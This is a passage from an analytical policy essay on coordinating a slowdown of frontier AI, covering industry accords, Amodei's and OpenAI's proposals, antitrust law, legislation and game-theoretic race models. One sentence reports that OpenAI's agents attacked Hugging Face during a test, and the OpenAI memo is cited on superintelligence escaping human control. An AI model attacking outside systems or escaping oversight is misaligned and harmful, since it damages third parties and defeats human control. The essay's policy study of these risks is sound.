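Publication may still be enough to support an agreement. If METR reported that Anthropic had secretly started a training run, competitors would know that they no longer had to hold back. But Anthropic would need the same information about its competitors, and it can't get that from evaluators placed only at Anthropic.

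### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September extended a weaker form of outside checking to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it and, according to Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They also promised internal controls overseen by a board committee. An auditor who visits a company may see far less than someone who works there every day. Still, the accord included Google, Meta and xAI, and an agreement among American developers would achieve little without them.

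The accord's three main promises concern how a company supervises itself, and a company could keep all of them while training models as fast as it can. The accord is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". In principle, a company might hesitate to break a promise to a president whose government buys its products and could regulate it. But Trump has said he doesn't want to put the brakes on AI, so he seems unlikely to punish anyone for going too fast.

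The accord may slightly strengthen one of the five conditions, trust, once the auditors report, but it doesn't change the payoffs. A company that slows down is as exposed as before, and its rivals gain just as much by overtaking it.

### Two proposals on one day

Two months later, both Amodei and OpenAI turned to the pace itself. Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, with five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers:

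1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
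4. A much more capable new model could not help to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop the training or release of models that had passed a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fifth principle comes closest to a limit on speed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the levels. His essay proposes no figures. He also describes Anthropic's own measures, including the delayed training run, as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals could not accuse the company of breaking its word if it dropped them.

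OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, followed within hours. It proposes that developers limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It also proposes that developers be required to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before a model passes each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because this has become harder as models have grown more capable.

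The first proposal goes further than Amodei's five principles. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Amodei's conditions concern whether safety work keeps up, so a company that met all of them could go on indefinitely. But OpenAI's proposal is also vaguer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea".

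In the memo, OpenAI says it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and gives its September pause as an example. Embedded evaluators in every company would provide that information.

Both companies propose that developers should have to prove their safeguards are good enough before passing certain levels of capability, and both want the same rule for everyone. They could probably agree on a text, but neither has offered to stop at a particular point if the other does.

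*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes one such commitment, in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. A company whose model failed would pause the relevant work and notify the others, which would pause theirs too. The companies would then analyse the danger, agree on precautions, and resume only when the precautions were good enough. In the loosest version only public pressure would hold them to this, while in stricter versions they would sign an agreement, share a single auditor or obey a law.

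A joint pause of this kind addresses exposure, because all the companies stop together and the one that discovers the danger does not fall behind. But a company that expects its discovery to halt the whole industry may prefer not to look very hard for danger, particularly if it is in the lead. This is one reason to let a shared auditor run the tests.

### How would companies measure a common limit?

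Companies that want to stop at the same point need to agree on how to recognise it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He wanted to base the limits, in his words, on "perplexity and other measurements" (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

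Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

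Developers usually work with the logarithm of this number. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones. That range is an extrapolation, not the limit he has in mind.

Such a measure has advantages for an agreement. It changes smoothly as models improve, and a developer can forecast it from smaller models before training a large one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The developer would therefore know if a planned run was likely to cross the agreed threshold, whereas a test for dangerous skills can only be run on a model that already exists.

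Pachocki concedes, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The first problem looks solvable. Each developer tests its models on different text, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because it uses a fixed sample of its own internal code. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and run every company's models on it, using arithmetic to adjust for the different ways companies divide text into tokens.

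The second is much harder to deal with. A company that had reached the agreed limit on perplexity could stop improving its model's predictions and spend the money on reasoning and further training instead. Its model would keep getting more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. Since o1, these techniques have accounted for much of what the best models can do. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore push companies to compete on these techniques instead.

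Exame adds that the number doesn't show whether a model is safe to use. Pachocki accepts that a standard would need several measures together. But the more measures it combines, the more room there is to dispute whether a company has breached it, and the companies then need somebody to settle the dispute.

### When does a joint slowdown break the law?

American competition law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A company may postpone a model on its own, even after seeing a rival postpone one. But if the two companies agree to delay, their agreement makes customers wait longer for a better product, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent. A public exchange of promises can be evidence of an agreement, even if nobody signs anything.

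Safety is a weak defence for an agreement to limit competition under US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that they should take that argument to Congress, because the law already assumes that competition is good. AI companies that agreed to compete less because competition is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

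Two cases about cars are closer to an agreed ceiling on AI. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public, rather than one that protected it. This should count in their favour, but they would have to persuade a court that the danger was real.

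Even an agreement that turns out to be lawful can be expensive. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to accept stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted, but dropped the matter a few months later. Customers can also sue, as the consumer suit *Buist v. Anthropic* shows, and a customer who wins an American antitrust case recovers three times the damage. By early November lawyers were publishing advice such as Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

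Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that he had in mind possible waivers for American companies. Whether they need a waiver depends on the agreement. Companies already face little legal risk if they admit evaluators, publish safety research, develop common tests through an open standards body or jointly ask Congress for a law. But few company lawyers would approve a joint ceiling on capability or a shared schedule of delays without some legal protection.

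Critics who call the request for an exemption a ruse can mean two things. One is that it gives the companies an excuse to carry on while saying that they would love to slow down but the law forbids it. Anthropic and OpenAI can partly answer this, since both have delayed work without waiting for permission. But companies can still use the excuse to avoid larger steps. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down could use the Justice Department's procedure for asking in advance whether it would object to a particular agreement.

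The other suspicion is that the companies want to form a cartel. Once rivals may discuss when to release their models, they may find it hard not to discuss prices or how to keep smaller competitors out. The usual reply is to make the antitrust exemption narrow and have officials attend the discussions. The Defense Production Act already allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, supervised by the competition authorities. It did so in 2020, when companies had to coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic, which is a reasonable precedent for an exemption with a fixed purpose and an end date. It also means that companies need the government's help to make the most ambitious kind of voluntary agreement.

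### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks objects to the rules the companies want. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a hostile article that quotes him at length. He grants that losing control of a superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but thinks the companies exaggerate it far beyond the evidence.

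By August 2026 Sacks was criticising a specific proposal, supported by Amodei and Hassabis, for a body modelled on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China pulled ahead. That wait would be harder on a start-up than on Anthropic.

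The companies' best reply is the scope of what they now propose. Amodei's five principles cover only developers at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a modest model would not have to file anything. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in many areas, and companies to remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness even if they obey the regulations. A company that wanted a federal rule favorable to itself would ask for the opposite on both points. The 60-to-90-day wait would also most constrain whichever company had the best model for building its successor.

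Anthropic's record on this is less consistent than the November essay. In September somebody leaked a draft federal bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state laws only in return for a very strong national standard, and that the company would revise the wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thought the draft's standard was far too weak to justify overriding them. Judged by the leaked draft alone, Sacks's suspicion would look better founded than it does after the essay.

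Sacks is also right that a start-up approaching the frontier would eventually have to follow the rules, and that the incumbents would by then be used to them. Almost any safety rule has this effect. Large drug companies handle clinical trials more easily than small ones do, and most people still want the trials. A rule that helps Anthropic can therefore still be justified if it reduces the danger enough to outweigh the burden on its competitors. Whether it does depends mostly on how large one thinks the danger is. Other critics find Amodei's proposals too weak. Common Dreams reports that one of them, Representative Casar, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

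### The companies that stay out

Amodei thinks restraint can spread without a law through what he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Top researchers are scarce, so losing them acts somewhat like a penalty for breaking a voluntary promise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and that its example isn't nearly good enough.

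Recruiting companies into an agreement can spread practices that cost each company little. It is less likely to spread a long delay, because the more competitors join a delay, the more a company gains by staying out. Suppose six companies each sell $60 billion a year, and a tenth of a company's customers would leave for a rival with a newer model. If one company delays, the other five split the $6 billion it loses, gaining $1.2 billion each. If five delay, the sixth gains $30 billion.

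An agreement that takes effect only when every company joins avoids this problem, but any one company can then block it by refusing to join. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches said at the time that Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge.

This is why the companies now ask for legislation. According to Diario TI, Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public, and that the rules should be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. He also expects legislation to be slow, so he wants companies to develop voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An American law would bind Meta and xAI whether or not they wanted to join, but it would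 not stop Moonshot from training its next model in China. It would also remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute have not conspired.

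## Why do governments hesitate to bind their own companies?

A law can remove a company's reward for carrying on while its rivals hold back. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two companies, each gains 10 if both delay a model and nothing if neither does. If only one delays, it loses 6 and the other gains 12. If the government fines any company that doesn't delay, a fine above 2 is enough when each company expects the other to obey, because carrying on then brings less than 10. A fine above 6 makes delay the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies then delay, so neither pays the fine and each gains 10 instead of nothing.

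The threat has to be believable, though. If the government catches only half the offenders, the fine must be twice as large. It must also be large compared with the business at stake. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than ten minutes.

### How the problem moves up to states

A national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. In the earlier example of six companies that each sell $60 billion a year, one that delays alone loses a tenth of its customers. If a law makes all six delay, none loses customers to another, but a foreign developer with a newer model could take a tenth of the whole market, or $36 billion in annual sales. The government could ban the foreign model at home, but customers in other countries could still switch to it.

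Governments also worry that companies will move. A frontier developer can't easily move its data centres and research staff, and it gains little by leaving if the law applies to everyone who sells in the country. But a law on sales doesn't cover training or internal use abroad, and companies can withhold their products. In 2024 Meta kept a new model out of the European Union, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable.

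The fear of losing a strategic lead is harder to answer, because a state that falls behind may lose military power as well as sales. The smaller the lead, the less a government can slow its companies without losing it. By one measure, the Chinese company Moonshot had almost caught up with OpenAI in November, so even a US delay of a few months might put China ahead.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

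Trump has cited China to argue against regulation since at least November 2025, when he wrote that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced the states' rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports that he said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that it pleased only China.

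On 8 November, five days after his party lost both houses of Congress, Trump sounded more flexible. He told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He claimed that China has no guardrails (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). His interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that China has the guardrails of a totalitarian state (Lautier, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*). Trump answered that whatever President Xi says is law there.

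Asked about Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did not say whether China would slow down. He said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The ministry also wants AI development to be open and inclusive, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Amodei had also asked in the essay for continued limits on chip sales to China, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. Beijing was therefore responding to a proposal that combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, and we can't tell from its answer how it would respond to a slowdown alone.

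### Which laws limit the pace?

Almost no governments require their own companies to restrain AI development. Most of the rules that governments have adopted or are debating require companies to disclose what they are doing or to let auditors check it.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | Could it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports | Not directly |
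| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House, under revision | Audits, model cards, incident reports | Not directly |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Keeping the ability to shut systems down | Yes, in an emergency |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Risk assessments, security, incident reports | It can keep a model off the European market |
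| China's rules for public AI services | In force since 2023 | Security assessment and registration | They can delay a launch, but not training |

Illinois regulates how people use AI. Since January 2026, the state has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. The transparency bill that OpenAI backed there would require disclosure from developers but would not limit how fast they develop AI.

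Two American state legislatures have passed stronger bills. In 2024 California's lawmakers approved SB 1047, which would have barred the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to the law California had since enacted.

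Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Much of the federal effort has gone into pre-empting, or overriding, state laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Trump then signed an executive order creating a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these steps was a statute.

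The FRONTIER Act would give AI developers duties that range from risk-management plans to independent audits and vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years and that a safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

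One of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum standard instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This version has better prospects than the original because Democrats take control of both houses in January. It still sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI.

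The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That is about an eighth of the daily revenue of a company with $60 billion in annual sales. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and incidents outside structured tests. Its sponsors introduced it in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that attack, because it began inside a test with an unreleased model.

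The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw its model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.8 billion for the same company. But the EU has postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027, and its duties for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Technical standards were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay. The postponed duties mostly concern how businesses use AI, so they would have done little to slow frontier developers.

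Britain has done less. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by September 2026 the government still had not listed a bill to introduce them among its plans. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' consent.

### When does regulating a race help?

Regulation can also make a race worse, at least in the model in *To regulate or not*, by the computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors. Developers race to finish *W* rounds of work. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost *c*, or skips them and works *s* times as fast. Developers share a small profit *b* each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize *B*. A developer that always skips precautions suffers a disaster with probability *p* and loses everything it has earned. Monitors may also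 catch it, and it then earns nothing for that round. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the profits along the way. Two careful developers share it. Two careless ones also share it and get there *s* times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. The group therefore does better with precautions when

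*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Caution doesn't necessarily spread even then. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. That is three times as much in total, before we count its speed and its risk. So caution spreads by itself only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

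Between the two thresholds the developers are in a dilemma. The next table applies the formulas to three values of *s*.

| Speed gained by skipping precautions | Chance of disaster at which skipping them is better for the group | Dilemma | Caution spreads by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 9% | 9% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 50% | Below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 100% | Below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |

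A rule that makes everyone take precautions helps at intermediate risks, where the dilemma arises. At higher risks developers are already careful, so the rule changes little. At lower risks it does harm, because it slows work whose expected benefits exceed its dangers. In a long race the prize is far away, so the profits of each round count for more and careful developers usually prevail. Developers can then be too cautious, and stricter monitoring can make the group worse off.

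A regulator rarely knows in advance how risky or how long a race will be. For this reason, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a different rule, under which developers may promise one another to take precautions and only those who break the promise are penalised. Careful developers protect themselves by taking precautions only when the other side has promised too. In the model, this rule produced more safety in the dilemma than punishment alone, and it still let developers move fast in low-risk races. A later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), adds that there is less conflict, and so less need for regulation, when some developers have far more connections and influence than others.

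These results leave out harm to the public, because the model defines "welfare" as the developers' average payoff. A disaster harms the careless developer or, in one version, the others in the race as well. That is how a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster could kill bystanders, precautions would be worthwhile at much lower risks. Still, the model shows how two people can agree on every formula but disagree about a law because they estimate the risk differently. If skipping precautions makes developers 50% faster, someone who puts the risk at 1% will see the law as a waste, while someone who puts it at 50% will think it essential.

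### Rivalry, lobbying or disbelief?

A government may hesitate to restrain its companies because it fears a foreign rival, because companies and investors lobby against restraint, or because it doesn't believe the danger is serious. The lobbying and disbelief would remain even if a rival such as China promised to slow down.

Fear of China is a poor explanation for some of the Trump administration's conduct. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. None of these provisions would have delayed a model by much. The administration's best defence is that fifty different sets of rules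 would slow companies down even if each set were light. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made that argument to Trump in the Oval Office three months earlier, warning that state laws could make America lose the AI race, as Hindustan Times' *The Silicon Valley Campaign to Win Trump Over on AI Regulation* reports.

But Huang was also lobbying for permission to sell advanced chips to China, and in December 2025 he got it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. A government that thought only about staying ahead of China would probably not have approved these sales. Supporters make a strategic argument for the sales, that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but it is also the argument that earns Nvidia the most money.

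Much other evidence points to lobbying and economic interest. Leading the Future, a political fund that AI companies and investors set up to oppose state regulation and support friendly candidates, had raised over $100 million by late 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The CCIA, a trade group of technology companies, estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster growth would bring in more tax. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, but the group makes its argument without mentioning China. Investors also press against regulation. On 5 November, after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%, and Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* links the nervousness to fears of tighter regulation.

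Yet the industry often loses. It lost the 99–1 vote in the Senate, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In Utah, the author of the bill that the White House opposed later unseated a sitting state senator in his party's primary with 69.5% of the vote. Lobbying works best on issues that few voters follow, and by late 2026 many voters were following AI. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

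Trump's statements support the third explanation, disbelief, at least as well as they support the first. In September he told an audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". When Douthat reminded him in November that people in the industry speak of a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, he said that the risk wasn't as real as people claimed and could be managed. Someone who believes this has little reason to slow down, with or without a rival. But the belief also suits a president who wants the growth, so the economic interest may have influenced it.

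The timing of Trump's change of tone also suggests that rivalry with China was not the only influence on what he said about guardrails. Between mid-September and 8 November, his party lost Congress, while China's position did not visibly change. However, he offered only words and kept his condition about China.

Governments do adopt rules despite the rivalry. China makes companies register public AI services before launch, and it treats domestic control and international competition as separate matters, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори*. Even the Trump administration temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Europe also regulates frontier developers, though this does little to slow its own AI development, because most of those developers are American.

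These cases show that a state can bind its own companies, but not that it would limit the pace of its whole industry. China's rules protect the Communist Party's control over information, so the government that accepts their drawbacks also gets the benefit. But by premise 1, a state that slows down to prevent a worldwide disaster shares the benefit with everyone, including its rival. A vote in Congress on limiting the whole industry's pace would be a better test, but Congress hasn't held one.

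### Export controls

American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China reflect the same concern about the lead. Amodei wants to keep them because he thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, but they are also part of his plan for a slowdown. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a larger lead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken. If Chinese developers lack chips, American ones can spend longer on safety and still stay ahead.

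In the invented figures for the two states, a state that held back alone gained safety worth 3,000 but lost 5,000 because its rival took the lead. If export controls kept China far enough behind to cut that loss to 2,000, the United States would come out 1,000 ahead by holding back, even while China raced. But if China held back, the United States would still do better by racing, with 8,000 instead of 6,000. A government could also use the extra time the controls provide to extend its lead.

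The same controls make restraint more dangerous for China. It is already short of chips, so if it held back alone, it would fall further behind. Its leaders also have reason to doubt that a country trying to weaken them would keep a bargain. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the United States will have less influence over how fast Chinese developers can advance.

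Supporters of the controls can answer that China had reasons to want its own chips anyway, and that a country with plenty of computing power has less need of an agreement. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint. In December, however, Congress was considering chip restrictions for the annual defence bill. One proposal, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar Chinese buyers from the most advanced chips for good. A president would then need Congress to change the law before offering those chips in a negotiation.

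## Do rival states have to race?

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would race ahead regardless. A government also needs to know whether it would still want to race if it were confident that its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, and in a trust dilemma it would not. Abraham and colleagues built their RAND model to work out when countries face each game.

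### The RAND model

In the model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the thinking that people now do in the economy and the military. Exactly one of them succeeds. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risks.

The country that builds AGI first receives *A*. The other receives *B*, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents shared dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

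Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, but it also brings on the cost *c*. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a trust dilemma when *c* is the larger of the two.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2. The head start is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. The next table gives one country's expected payoffs for a low and a high cost of acceleration.

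| Own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 | 54 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 26 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, even though both would get 60 if they both held back and only 50 if they both accelerated. When the cost is 30, each country does best by matching its rival.

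A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate in both cases, and would do so even if *c* were 1,000, because the model assumes that the rival's acceleration already creates the full danger and a second country adds nothing to it by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits. If the second country to accelerate added another 30 to the cost, two accelerating countries would get 0 each, while a country that kept to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival would still get 6. The baseline pace would then be best whatever the rival did, which is harmony. In the model as it stands, harmony is possible only if going slower makes a country more likely to be first, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic.

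They acknowledge other simplifications too. Both countries have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the danger, and they choose at the same time. The model also ignores differences in what the two countries want from AI. There is some evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models and China on using AI widely. If so, being first may be worth less to China, and a smaller danger would persuade it to slow down.

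The baseline pace is also a mild form of restraint, because neither country stops and AGI still arrives. We can use the model to assess whether states might agree to be more careful, but not whether they would agree to a ban.

### When repetition helps

Game theorists have long known that repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, and countries can change their pace from year to year. In the invented example of two states, each gains 6,000 if both hold back, 8,000 if it races while the other holds back, and nothing if both race. Suppose they choose every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. A state that races first gains an extra 2,000 that year but loses 6,000 in every later year.

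Let *δ* be the weight of next year's payoff compared with this year's. A state that always holds back gets a total of 6,000/(1 − *δ*), while one that defects gets 8,000 once. Restraint is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (8,000 − 6,000)/8,000 = 0.25

Next year therefore needs to count only a quarter as much as this year. Most governments are probably patient enough for that. But *δ* also depends on how likely the contest is to continue, and a decisive victory would end it. If a state could use one year's head start to gain permanent dominance, its rival could no longer punish it.

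A known end date would also undermine restraint. If both states knew that the contest would finish in 2030, neither would have a reason to hold back that year. Because both would race in 2030 anyway, the threat of punishment would not deter either from racing in 2029, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Abraham and colleagues avoid a fixed end by letting AGI arrive at random. In each round it fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries choose again. The model also includes what they earn from ordinary AI in the meantime. If we leave those earnings out, two countries that punish defection permanently can keep to the baseline pace when

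(1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

If one country defects, both accelerate from then on, which makes the cost *c* permanent. But the defector benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. In the example with a cost of 10 and a head start worth 24, restraint can last if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 10/24, or about 42%.

A round here is the time a country takes to notice a defection and react. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Restraint would fail if each country needed a year to react, but it could last if each needed only a month, because the chance of AGI arriving in any one round would then be about 6%. An agreement is also harder to keep once AGI seems close, because a country that cheats is then more likely to win before others can respond.

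Earnings from ordinary AI make restraint easier if countries earn more when both go slowly than when both accelerate. This could happen if acceleration meant building far more data centres to serve much the same customers. But in the model, acceleration affects who gets AGI and how dangerous it is, not how soon it arrives. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons people give for slowing down, which is to gain time for safety research.

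### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) responded in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for AGI would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept supporters' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that under these assumptions the race is a trust dilemma.

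| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

These payoffs come from their text. Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, if we read the row player's payoff first, as is usual. With the table's payoffs, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

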